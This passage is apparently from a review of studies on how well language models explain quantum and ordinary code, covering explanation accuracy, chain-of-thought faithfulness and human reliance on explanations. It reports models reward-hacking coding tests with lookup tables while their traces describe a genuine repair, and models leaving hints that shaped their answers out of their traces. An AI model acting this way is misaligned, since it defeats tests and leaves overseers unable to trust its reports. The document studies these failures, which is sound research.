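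Astra's first proposal reached the lowest energy, to within a millionth, in 77 of the 90 problems. Farias and colleagues checked two of Astra's explanations against numerical calculations. According to Astra's explanation for a four-qubit problem, the circuit put every qubit in the plus state, so that the two-qubit gates would add only a global phase, and then rotated the qubits into position. The calculations supported the claims the researchers checked.

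For a problem with 12 qubits and 108 angles, Astra wrote that its state satisfied all 12 constraints and would have an energy of zero. The calculated energy was 0.5, and the state's fidelity with the correct state was only about 0.5. Readers could not have spotted the error from the wording, since both accounts were brief, technical and confident.

Farias and colleagues chose these two cases for contrast, so the cases can't be used to estimate an error rate. Thirteen proposals missed the lowest energy, and any claim in those 13 accounts that the proposal would reach it was false. The researchers searched all 90 accounts for certain words and found that 86 mentioned energy, but they didn't check whether the accounts were correct.

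### Recognising that two circuits match

An explanation may also claim that one circuit can replace another, for instance that the gates H, X and H in a row do the same as a single Z. Mondal's *QuantumSemEval* tested 13 models on this kind of judgement, using 260 pairs of quantum programs, half of them equivalent. The models reliably recognised the pairs that were not equivalent. But on the equivalent pairs, the best model scored 70.8%, and most scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

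A model that tends to answer "different" whenever two programs look different would produce this pattern. Its good score on the non-equivalent pairs would then be weak evidence that it understands the circuits. Equivalence is also harder to prove than non-equivalence, because equivalent circuits must agree on every input, while a single input with different results proves that two circuits differ. Astra's 29 correct outputs came from an easier task, in which every circuit started from one known state.

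A user who asks a model to compare two versions of a circuit should therefore be more suspicious when it says they differ than when it says they are equivalent, because it may be treating a harmless rewrite as a bug. This could easily happen after compilation, which replaces familiar gates with ones the chip supports.

### Writing out the state after every gate

A model could also write down the full quantum state after each gate, so a program can check every step. Ip and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to do this. Each line of its trace contains the gate, a few words of description and the resulting list of amplitudes. For example, after `circuit.h(0)` on a qubit in state |1⟩, the list is [1/√2, −1/√2]. The training circuits had one to five qubits and up to 50 gates.

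Ip and colleagues measured each written state by its fidelity, the squared overlap with the true state. The plus and minus states have a fidelity of 0 with each other, so fidelity detects sign errors that counting measurement results would miss. Average fidelity stayed above 99% from the first gate to the last for circuits without adjustable rotations, and above 95% for circuits with them.

These traces are explanations only in a narrow sense, because they give the state after each gate but not what the gates are for. The model was very accurate at tracing circuits of the size it had trained on. The table shows several models' F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, for predicting the most likely outcomes of circuits without adjustable rotations.

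| Model | 1 to 5 qubits | 6 or 7 qubits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.616 | 0.476 |
| Trained on traces | 0.988 | 0.000 |
| Trained on traces, then by reinforcement learning | 0.967 | 0.045 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model | 0.729 | 0.721 |

The model trained on traces failed completely at six qubits, even though the larger circuits had at most 20 gates. Both trained models did far worse on the larger circuits than the model they started from, though Ip and colleagues emphasise that reinforcement learning recovered some of the lost ability. The training therefore seems to have damaged a general skill while teaching a narrow one.

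One example circuit has six qubits and three gates: an X on q3 and an H on each of q0 and q1. Its state has 64 amplitudes, but both trained models wrote lists of 32. The model trained without reinforcement learning then predicted five-bit strings. The one trained with it correctly predicted four six-bit strings, each with a probability of 0.25. Its written states were the wrong size throughout, so the answer can't simply have been read off them, and checking only the final answer would have missed the error.

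The study also shows that a good description can easily mislead a Qiskit user. Qwen3-8B puts q0 on the left by default, and Ip and colleagues kept that order in the training traces, although the circuits are in Qiskit, which puts q0 on the right. GPT-OSS-120B used Qiskit's order. The researchers converted the correct answers to each model's convention before marking, which is fair when testing whether a model can simulate a circuit. But a user who ran one of these programs would see the bits in the opposite order from the trained Qwen3-8B's description.

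### Finding faults and reading diagrams

A good description of a faulty program should mention the fault. Cassieri, Scanniello and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rules*, had language models look for ten known kinds of problem in 55 Qiskit programs. One such problem is a loop that measures some qubits and then applies gates to them again on its next pass. The model first planned how to detect the problem and summarised the code, then listed the faulty lines with an explanation. Two versions of the method had F1 scores of 0.70 and 0.68, compared with 0.41 for LintQ, an existing rule-based tool.

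These scores measure whether the model found the problems, not whether its explanations were right. Most of the ten problems are violations of good practice that a reader can recognise without knowing what the program is for, such as unused qubits or too few classical bits to hold the results. The Bernstein-Vazirani circuit without `qc.x(3)` has none of them, so a model could check for all ten and still not notice that the gate is missing.

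Textbooks and papers usually present circuits as diagrams. *Quantum Circuit Vision* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gave three Claude models 132 diagrams and asked for code in Amazon's Braket library. It then compared each program's operation with the correct one on every possible input, ignoring global phase. This tests whether a model can read a circuit, but it doesn't produce an explanation to grade. In a single run, Claude Opus 4.6 got 78% of the diagrams right, Sonnet 4.6 got 77% and Haiku 4.5 got 43%.

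Some failures came from calls to Braket functions that don't exist, which suggests the model had read the diagram correctly. But 22 of Opus's 28 failures were programs that ran but performed the wrong operation. Haiku often misread the diagram. It left out gates, put them on the wrong qubits or reversed a CNOT. Reversing a CNOT is the mistake that makes the Bernstein-Vazirani circuit print 000.

Liu and colleagues found that models were more likely to fail on deeper circuits, which have more layers of gates, and that the number of qubits made no significant difference after accounting for depth. Depth explained only about 13% of the variation. One circuit with eight qubits and 20 gates in a regular pattern came out perfectly, while a smaller, irregular one failed. Ip and colleagues found instead that the number of qubits mattered most and depth least. The results probably differ because the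 tasks did. A model copying a diagram has more to copy as the circuit gets deeper, whereas each added qubit doubles the number of amplitudes a model must get right when writing out the state.

Liu and colleagues also tried having the models describe each diagram before writing any code. The models had to count the qubits, list the gates from left to right and identify each control and target. This occasionally helped. Haiku, for example, called a nonexistent function for a three-qubit gate, but chose the right one after describing the diagram. But across 21 circuits with five runs each, the descriptions made no significant difference to any model. For Opus and Sonnet, the researchers could rule out an average effect of more than ten percentage points in either direction. They didn't check whether the descriptions were correct, so the models may have described the diagrams correctly and gained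 nothing from it, or made the same mistakes in the description as in the code.

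## Do explanations reflect how the model reached its code?

A correct description of a circuit doesn't show why the model wrote that circuit. There seems to be no published test of whether models' explanations of their quantum code reflect how the models reached that code. Farias and colleagues collected GPT-6 Astra's explanations of its proposals, but didn't use them to judge the proposals or claim that the explanations were faithful.

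The evidence therefore comes from other tasks, mostly ordinary Python, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Most of it concerns reasoning traces, because text that a model writes before its answer can influence that answer.

### Through the trace or around it

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, treat faithfulness as a question of how information gets from the prompt (P) to the answer (A). In faithful reasoning it passes through the chain of thought (C), so the route is P → C → A. In unfaithful reasoning some of it takes a shortcut, P → A, and the trace leaves it out. They set three requirements:

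- The trace is **sufficient** if someone who reads it is left with little uncertainty about the answer. In symbols, the entropy H(A | C) is low.
- It is **complete** if the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the trace is known, so that I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. Here I stands for mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another.
- It is **necessary** if changing the trace changes the answer.

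In the earlier example, a model's trace explained where it put the CNOTs but not that it had copied the other gates from the prompt. The trace is sufficient for placing the CNOTs, but it is incomplete. If a tester changes the positions in the trace and the model still puts the CNOTs in their original places, the trace was also not necessary.

### Code that cheats while the trace describes a repair

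Jia and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters to repair faulty programs from coding contests. Each prompt contained the faulty code and some tests, and training rewarded any program that passed those tests. A model could earn the reward by fixing the bug or by writing a lookup table, which pairs each test input with its expected output and is useless for any other input.

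The smaller model soon passed nearly all the visible tests, but its pass rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32% as lookup tables became more common. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the traces almost never contained the lookup table that the program then used. The larger model showed similar trends. Jia and colleagues searched the traces for lookup code. This search would miss a trace that described the lookup table only in words, but they also ran checks with a language model as judge.

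The same trick is easy in Qiskit. A program that applies X to q1 and q2 and then measures will print 110 without querying any function, yet the model's reasoning trace could still contain a correct derivation of phase kickback. The reinforcement learning that IBM tried on its Qiskit models also rewards passing tests, whether or not the reasoning is true. Nobody seems to have checked whether those models learned this trick.

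Changes to the training can make the cheating visible in the trace. In one method, CoT Gradient, only the trace's tokens contribute directly to updates of the model's parameters. Another, Update Mask, stops the answer's tokens from attending to the prompt during those updates. Both methods made the lookup table appear in the trace much more often. A third method, which disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, had a similar effect, but a fourth, which blocks only the training signal from answer to prompt, had almost none. The model kept cheating under all four, so a reader could spot the lookup table in the trace but would still not have a working repair.

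### Cutting a trace short

A researcher can test how much of a trace the code depends on by deleting the end of the trace, having a model write the program from the rest, and comparing the results. Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* with traces from four open models on 866 Python tasks. They kept the first quarter, half or three quarters of each trace and gave it to Qwen3-32B along with the original task. They switched off Qwen's reasoning so that it couldn't replace the missing part.

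The table shows the share of correct programs on HumanEval Pro, a set of 164 tasks that each require one function and then a harder one that uses it.

| Source of the trace | Full trace | First half | First quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76.8% | 74.2% | 72.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.3% | 76.2% | 72.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.7% | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 77.4% | 75.8% | 74.0% |

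None of the drops was statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence against a real effect than it sounds. All four scores fell when only a quarter of the trace was left, and a test on 164 tasks can easily miss a drop of a few points. Huang and colleagues also corrected for 180 comparisons, which makes real differences harder to detect.

More importantly, Qwen3-32B solved 71.1% of these tasks in separate runs with no trace. The full traces raised this by only six to eight points, so most of the correct programs probably didn't need a trace. On MBPP Pro, a similar set of 374 tasks, reasoning raised Qwen's score from 68.1% to 69.5% while using a median of more than 2,000 tokens per task. That difference could be chance. The bug-fixing tasks are less informative because no more than 8.7% of them were solved in any version of the test.

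Qwen3-32B wrote all the new programs, including those based on the other models' traces. These results therefore show whether a trace contains enough information for Qwen to write working code, but not whether the model that wrote the trace relied on it.

Reading the trace can't show how the model reached its code either. Huang and colleagues labelled 3,943 passages from 104 traces by function. In code generation, 43.0% of passages worked out a plan and 34.3% checked a proposed solution. But they point out that a passage checking a solution doesn't show that the model checked it internally.

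The form of a trace can still help predict errors. In *Playing Psychic*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) converted traces from coding tasks into trees that show where the text continues, contradicts or rephrases an earlier passage. A simple classifier that used features of the trees and traces predicted whether the answer was right with up to 89% accuracy. This doesn't show that convoluted traces cause mistakes, because a trace may be convoluted just because the task was hard.

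### Putting a mistake into the trace

Researchers can also corrupt the trace without shortening it. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Lanham and others tested Claude models in 2023 by cutting traces short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing the text. How much the answer depended on the trace varied considerably by task.

For a quantum circuit, the tester could change "1s at q1 and q2" in the trace to "1s at q0 and q2" and then let the model write the code. If one CNOT moves to q0, the model used the trace. If the CNOTs don't move, the result is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the trace, or it may have corrected the planted error using the correct string, which is still in the prompt.

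Jia and colleagues have a neat way to compare the two sources. They trained a small model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right three times out of four. When the guess appeared in both the prompt and the trace, they changed one copy at a time and measured how far each change shifted the probabilities of the possible answers. They combined the two shifts in a single score:

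(trace shift − prompt shift) / (trace shift + prompt shift)

A positive score means the copy in the trace has more influence on the answer, and a negative score means the copy in the prompt does. Under ordinary reinforcement learning the score became increasingly negative, so the trace had less and less influence on the answer even when it mentioned the guess. A tester could apply the same method to a hidden string that appears in both the request and the trace, and check which copy the CNOTs match.

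### Planting a hint in the prompt

In the most common test of completeness, a researcher asks the model the same question twice, the second time with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches its answer to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a complete trace would mention the hint. The disclosure rate is the share of switched answers whose traces mention the hint.

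Turpin and others used an early version of the test in 2023. According to Young, they attributed answers to authority figures or arranged the examples in the prompt so that the positions of the correct answers followed a pattern. Both changes influenced the models' answers to a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations didn't mention them.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and others applied the test to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, as Young reports. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that disclosed it, so length is not evidence of openness. A model trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward disclosed them less than 2% of the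 time.

Those two models are now well behind the best. Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The 41,832 runs work out to one run without a hint and six with hints for each question and model. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, or about 29% of the hinted runs. The rate at which models disclosed the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It depended more on model family and training method than on size.

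Disclosure also varied with the kind of hint. Models disclosed hints that appealed to consistency 35.5% of the time and a user's suggested answer 53.9% of the time. Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this carries over to code, explanations may often fail to disclose where a circuit came from, because a good example circuit in the prompt is a helpful hint.

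Many users of a coding assistant will read only its final answer, which is less likely than the trace to mention the hint. In a keyword search, Young found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and then suppress it, but the hint may also be missing because a final answer is a short summary that leaves out most of what is in the trace.

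These rates are less precise than they look. In earlier work, Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Jia and colleagues had four frontier models judge the traces of two smaller models on difficult science questions. They counted a trace as faithful only if it explicitly acknowledged the hint's influence. The faithfulness rates were 89.4% for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

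Disclosure can also fall during training that involves no hints. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems in the ordinary way, then tested it with wrong hints. The model disclosed the hints less often as training went on. A version trained with CoT Gradient mentioned the hint in about 90% of the traces that followed it. The two versions solved problems without hints equally well, and they followed wrong hints about equally often.

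*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a version of the test in which the researchers planted the hint in the trace. For example, they inserted a passage with an instruction to leave Einstein out of an answer that would normally include him, because pseudo-scientific groups had adopted him. Other passages gave an extreme reason, such as hatred of humans. The traces affected the answers, but the models didn't disclose this. So even if a trace did shape the code, a later explanation may not report its contents.

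### Right answers from invalid steps

A program cannot check every sentence of a trace on a multiple-choice question. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using artificial school mathematics problems. A generator writes each problem and records which quantities depend on which, so a program can check every step of a solution.

Researchers trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on valid solutions to problems of up to 15 operations, then tested the models on longer problems.

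| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

The last column gives the share of correct answers, not of all problems. At 23 operations, slightly over half of these invalid traces contained no arithmetic or formal error, so their mistakes can be found only by comparing the trace with the problem. In one example from Puduppully and colleagues, each marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands, so a step that uses the number of manatees instead of the number of glands still produces the right result. Similarly, an explanation of the Bernstein-Vazirani circuit could wrongly attribute the sign on q2 to the CNOT on q1 and still end with the correct string.

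An invalid explanation can still be faithful, though, because the network may have used the number of manatees. Puduppully and colleagues say that they didn't measure whether the traces record the computation that produced the answers.

One of their experiments offers a clue about where the steps come from. In training, the question always asked for the last quantity in a chain of calculations. When the researchers kept the text of a problem but asked for a different quantity, most traces changed to match. But among correct answers to problems with 20 operations, the share of traces with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% when the problems contained more irrelevant information. Nearly all the extra steps led towards the quantity the original question would have asked for. A model that keeps the X and H on q3 when the helper is already in the minus state would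 be making the same kind of mistake, by repeating familiar steps after the request has changed.

### Comparing the account with the network

If researchers can measure what a network does, they can compare it with the model's own account. In the best-known case, described in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One route through the network estimated the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

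That description explains addition correctly but misreports what the network did. The model's training data presumably included many accounts of carrying the 1 and none of the model's own internal computation. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) mentions this sort of mismatch on addition as a sign that a trace may not reflect the model's actual strategy.

A model could easily make the same substitution when explaining code for a textbook quantum algorithm, since it has probably read far more derivations of phase kickback than it needs to write one. But the addition case involves only one model and a sum it could do without writing out intermediate steps.

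### When the model can't do without the trace

Results so far mostly suggest that traces don't reliably reflect how a model reached its answer, but many of these tests used questions that a model can often answer without writing out any reasoning. On harder tasks, there is a good argument that the model has to rely partly on the trace to reach its answer.

A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of successive steps before it produces the next token. Nwadike and colleagues argue that a single pass therefore can't be expected to handle computations that need more successive steps as the input grows, such as an open-ended search. A trace gets around this limit because the model can write down an intermediate result, read it back on the next pass and continue from there. They cite an idealised analysis in which a model that may write t(n) tokens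 for an input of length n can simulate any t(n)-step computation on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

If a task needs more steps than a model's layers can perform, the intermediate results have to be somewhere in the text, so a monitor that reads the text has a chance of finding them. Young cites Baker and others for the related view that traces can be very informative for monitoring even when they don't exactly mirror the model's computation.

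The school mathematics experiment shows the effect. Puduppully and colleagues also trained models with no traces, with traces from unrelated problems, and with traces in which they had scrambled the tokens of the opening sentences. The table gives the share of correct answers. A model that always answered zero would get about 15% of the answers right.

| Traces in training | 15 operations | 20 operations |
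|---|---|---|
| Valid | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| From another problem | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| None | 24.7% | 18.0% |

A trace can be necessary for the model's answer but useless to a reader. Without a trace, the model almost always fails at 15 operations, so the valid traces must contribute something. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model still got three quarters of the answers right, although it began every trace with a jumble of tokens that no person could follow.

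I expect this to be less of a problem in ordinary models, which learn from readable text. There is some evidence that other models can use the content of their traces. Bachmann and colleagues gave weaker models the beginning of a stronger model's trace on competition mathematics problems. As little as 20% of the trace could help a weaker model with problems it had previously failed. Even Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, did significantly better with part of a trace from a different developer's model, GPT-OSS-20B.

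To find the steps that matter, Bachmann and colleagues in the same study define the potential of a partial trace as the probability that the model will reach the right answer if it continues from there. They estimated it by having the model finish each partial trace 128 times. A sharp rise in potential marks a step that the model often fails to find. If the potential is still near zero just before the end and then jumps, the model probably guessed. This late jump occurred in 20% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's successful traces on one set of competition problems, but in none of Qwen3-32B's.

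A step that leaves the potential unchanged may still be essential. For example, the model might need to work through a long multiplication but be able to do it reliably every time, so deleting it changes nothing as long as the model can write it again. A truncation test that lets the model go on reasoning can therefore make a necessary step look unnecessary.

### Which circuits need written steps?

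A model almost certainly doesn't need written reasoning steps to produce the Bernstein-Vazirani circuit. To place each CNOT, it only has to find the next 1 in the secret string, regardless of where the earlier CNOTs went. A longer string can therefore add lines of code without lengthening the chain of reasoning. The rest of the circuit is the same every time, so the model can recall it. A reasoning trace for this circuit may be faithful, but the necessity argument gives no reason to think so.

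Keeping track of qubits on a chip is a better candidate. Every SWAP exchanges two qubits, so the position of q1 after 20 SWAPs depends on all 20 and their order. A model that writes down the positions after each SWAP can work from that record, and a mistake in it should lead to a gate on the wrong qubit. Working out the output of a long circuit that entangles its qubits is similar, because each state depends on the one before.

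Even then, the model may not use the steps it writes. The model that Ip and colleagues trained got a six-qubit circuit right despite writing states of the wrong size. It could probably work out the answer without the written steps because the circuit had only three gates.

Two features of programming complicate the argument. First, the model reads the program back as it writes, so variable names, comments and earlier gates can hold intermediate results. A model could therefore work step by step in the code and produce a trace that plays no part in that work. Second, if the assistant runs a simulator, the simulator does the hard calculation and the model only has to copy the result.

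A tester can check whether a trace is needed by making the same request many times with reasoning on and off. If the success rate barely changes, the necessity argument doesn't apply. Cruz-Benito and Faro got mixed results from asking for explicit reasoning, which hints that the argument won't apply to many textbook exercises, but a proper test would have to switch the reasoning off.

### A hint test for quantum code

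For circuits that a model can write from memory, a hint test is a more practical first test. Function names make good hints because they are common in real requests and easy to change. Suppose the request describes a W state, an equal superposition of the bit strings with a single 1, but the function to complete is named `ghz_state`. A GHZ state is an equal superposition of the all-0s and all-1s strings, so a model that follows the name will write the wrong circuit.

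The test could run as follows. All the numbers are invented.

1. Write 100 requests for various circuits, each with a neutral function name such as `build_circuit`, and collect the model's programs.
2. Replace each neutral name with the name of a different circuit, leave everything else alone, and collect the programs again.
3. Compare each pair by what the circuits do, ignoring global phase. Say that 40 of the 100 circuits have changed.
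4. Read the explanations of those 40 and count the ones that give the function name as a reason. Say that 10 do.

The disclosure rate is 10/40, or 25%. The tester should count disclosures in the trace and in the final explanation separately, because Young found a large gap between them. An explanation that merely repeats the function name shouldn't count as disclosure, because nearly every explanation of the code will contain that name.

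The 25% is probably too low. Models don't always write the same circuit twice, so some of the 40 would have changed without the misleading name, and their explanations had no influence to disclose. To estimate how many, the tester runs the 100 requests once more with another neutral name, such as `make_circuit`. If 15 circuits change this time, about 15 of the original 40 changes were probably chance as well. That leaves 25 that the misleading name caused. If all 10 disclosures belong to those 25, the corrected rate is 10/25, or 40%. The general formula is

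corrected rate = observed rate / (1 − c/h)

where h is the number of circuits that changed with the misleading name and c is the number that changed with the second neutral name. Here it gives 0.25 / (1 − 15/40) = 0.40.

The correction matters less if the tester counts only changes towards the circuit that the misleading name describes, because a request for a W state might produce various faulty circuits by accident, but seldom an exact GHZ state. Young set the models to choose the most likely token each time, which should also reduce chance changes, but one plain run per question isn't enough to measure how many remained.

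Even a test of 100 requests is small. With 40 changed circuits, an observed rate of 25% is compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 40%, before any correction. The result would also apply only to misleading names. A model might disclose every misleading name but never mention that it copied the rest of the circuit from an example in its instructions, so the tester would also have to plant examples, comments and outdated documentation.

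## Do explanations help people catch wrong code?

A false explanation does little damage if readers notice the mistake. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from ordinary code and general questions. In those settings, explanations tend to make people more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it is right.

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Kou and colleagues (2023) found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. People in their user study overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time. They still preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time, because the answers were comprehensive and well worded. Models have improved a great deal since then, but people may not have become better at noticing their errors.

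### True comments on wrong code

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested this more directly with 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a condition is false. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written assertions about what short functions should return. The programmers assumed that each function was correct and decided whether its assertion was also correct. In most cases they also saw a comment explaining the assertion.

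Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, so they accepted about half of the mistakes. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether they were right or wrong. Experience made no detectable difference.

In one example, a function returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. The incorrect assertion kept duplicates from the first list. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function returns [1], but the assertion required [1, 1]. Only 10% of people who saw this assertion spotted the mistake, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

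Comments didn't improve accuracy, even when they described the assertion exactly, and people with an exact comment took about 20 seconds longer than people with none. When comments left out a condition, accuracy was significantly lower than with exact comments. It was also lower than with no comment (54.3% compared with 62.7%), though that gap could be due to chance. Confidence was significantly higher with these incomplete comments than with no comment (4.25 compared with 3.99).

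An exact comment on a wrong assertion doesn't help the reader catch the error, because it accurately describes wrong code. They still have to compare it with what the function should do, and now have more to read. Similarly, a correct explanation of the Bernstein-Vazirani circuit without `qc.x(3)` would describe the helper as being in the plus state, which would alert only a reader who already knew that it should be in the minus state.

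### How explanations affect acceptance

The largest of these experiments used difficult factual questions, not code. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues put the questions to 308 American adults and showed them answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both. The table shows how often participants answered correctly, and how confident they were when Theta was wrong.

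| What Theta provided | Right answers when Theta was right | Right answers when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 4.92 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.47 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 5.43 |
| All three | 79.9% | 23.1% | 5.61 |

Explanations led people towards Theta's answer in both cases. Sources helped in both cases, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. The scores in the third column are low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study.

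Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants answered correctly 30.3% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it didn't. Because there were only three such explanations, differences between the questions may account for some of the difference in accuracy.

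Comments also make programmers more likely to use a model's code. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, had 173 programmers attempt a JavaScript problem, then gave them an AI-generated solution and let them revise their own. When the AI's solution had comments, programmers submitted code significantly more similar to it, regardless of their expertise. The experiment measured adoption, so it doesn't show whether the comments helped anyone reject bad code.

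People can agree with a model less when it explains more. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), 34 participants reviewed nine proposed changes to Python code, and GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each one. Participants agreed with the model 66.7% of the time when they saw only its recommendation and 89.2% when they also saw its reasons. Agreement was lower, at 77.5%, when the tool added detailed notes on particular lines, although participants reported the most trust in this version.

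The notes may have given people more to object to. One participant noticed that the model's reasons contradicted its recommendation and overruled it. However, the difference between the two versions with reasons wasn't statistically significant after correction, and a programming error had made the task assignment uneven. Because the model's recommendations always matched the project's decisions, the study can't show whether explanations help people catch a wrong recommendation.

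### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that results differ because people weigh the effort of checking an AI system against the benefit of getting the answer right. In its experiments, when the task was harder, people used the explanations and relied less on wrong predictions than people who saw no explanation. Over-reliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand, and fell when people could earn a larger bonus for doing the task properly.

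An explanation should therefore help when checking it takes less effort than checking the code. Otherwise, a busy reader may skip the check and judge the explanation by how expert it sounds. A language model can write a false explanation as fluently as a true one, so the reader gains confidence without much evidence. The Brazil example was unusual because anyone could check it with a little arithmetic.

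Even motivated readers may fail to catch wrong code from an explanation. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed ten marketing and sales professionals written explanations of eight AI data analyses, but not the code. The researchers checked beforehand that the explanations matched the code, warned participants that the AI often makes mistakes, and offered the best performers a bonus. Participants still missed many flaws, including some serious ones that nobody noticed.

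In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed the mistake. In a second survey, with new explanations divided into clear steps, eight of nine people noticed it. When each step also came with two alternatives, only four of nine did. But on four of the eight tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws. These results give only mixed support to the earlier suggestion that an explanation should name an alternative, and the samples are tiny.

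Participants were also better at finding explicit mistakes than omissions. This suggests that the missing `qc.x(3)` would be harder to catch than an incorrect line, because every remaining line in the circuit is correct.

### Checking a quantum circuit

A programmer who doubts an explanation of ordinary code can pause the program and print a variable, but measuring a qubit on a quantum processor generally changes its state. *Challenges and Practices in Quantum Software Testing and Debugging* (2025), a survey of quantum developers, lists being unable to inspect the state at runtime as a debugging challenge. Developers can run the program many times and count the results, but the counts may not reveal a wrong phase.

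A simulator can print the complete state, which has eight amplitudes for three qubits and over a billion for 30. Reading the state of a small circuit is often easier than reading an explanation. Users need explanations more for large circuits, but they may have no complete state to check them against.

A good explanation can make the check easier by suggesting a test. For the state mentioned earlier, (|011⟩ − |100⟩)/√2, an explanation might say that the two terms have opposite signs. The user can test this by adding an H gate to each qubit just before measuring. The correct state then gives only strings with an odd number of 1s, while the same state with a plus sign gives only strings with an even number.

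This takes one extra line and a separate set of runs. If the original counts also show only 011 and 100, each half the time, the two results together confirm the state. On real hardware, noise will add some other strings. Many users wouldn't think of this test, but they could easily run it if the explanation included it. An explanation like "Entanglement and interference create the required phase" sounds more expert but doesn't include a test they can run.

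A similar test works for the helper qubit in Bernstein-Vazirani. If the user stops the circuit before the CNOTs, applies an H gate to the helper and measures it, the result is 1 when `qc.x(3)` is present and 0 when it is missing. The explanation has to include the expected result, or the user won't know that 0 indicates an error.

### Marking uncertain code

An assistant could show people where to look instead of explaining everything. The wavy underline that programmers liked in the workshops described earlier does this by marking code that the model considered improbable. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) tested the idea with 30 programmers at a large technology company, who had up to ten minutes to repair each of three faulty Python programs generated by Codex, a now-obsolete OpenAI model.

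For one program the tool highlighted nothing, and for another it highlighted low-probability tokens. For the third, it highlighted tokens that most people in an earlier group had changed when repairing the same code.

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens others had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
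| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Rated usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. People were significantly faster with highlights based on earlier repairs than with highlights based on probability, and rated them more useful. People with the repair-based highlights also added significantly less code than people with no highlights.

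The low-probability highlights often marked correct code, such as `class` and `return`. Programmers changed 26.1% of low-probability tokens when the tool highlighted them and 23.2% when it didn't, so highlighting had little effect. Highlighting the tokens that other programmers had changed raised the share changed from 46.5% to 64.7%. But those highlights relied on earlier repairs of the same programs, and a real assistant would have to predict the repairs for new code.

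A newer study, *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), gives another reason to doubt highlights based on probability. It compared the average probability that models gave to the tokens in working and failing programs. On two sets of short Python problems, this average was typically above 0.90 for both kinds of program, and on one set the two averages differed by only 0.007 to 0.012. On the harder BigCodeBench, some models gave a higher average probability to their failing programs than to their working ones.

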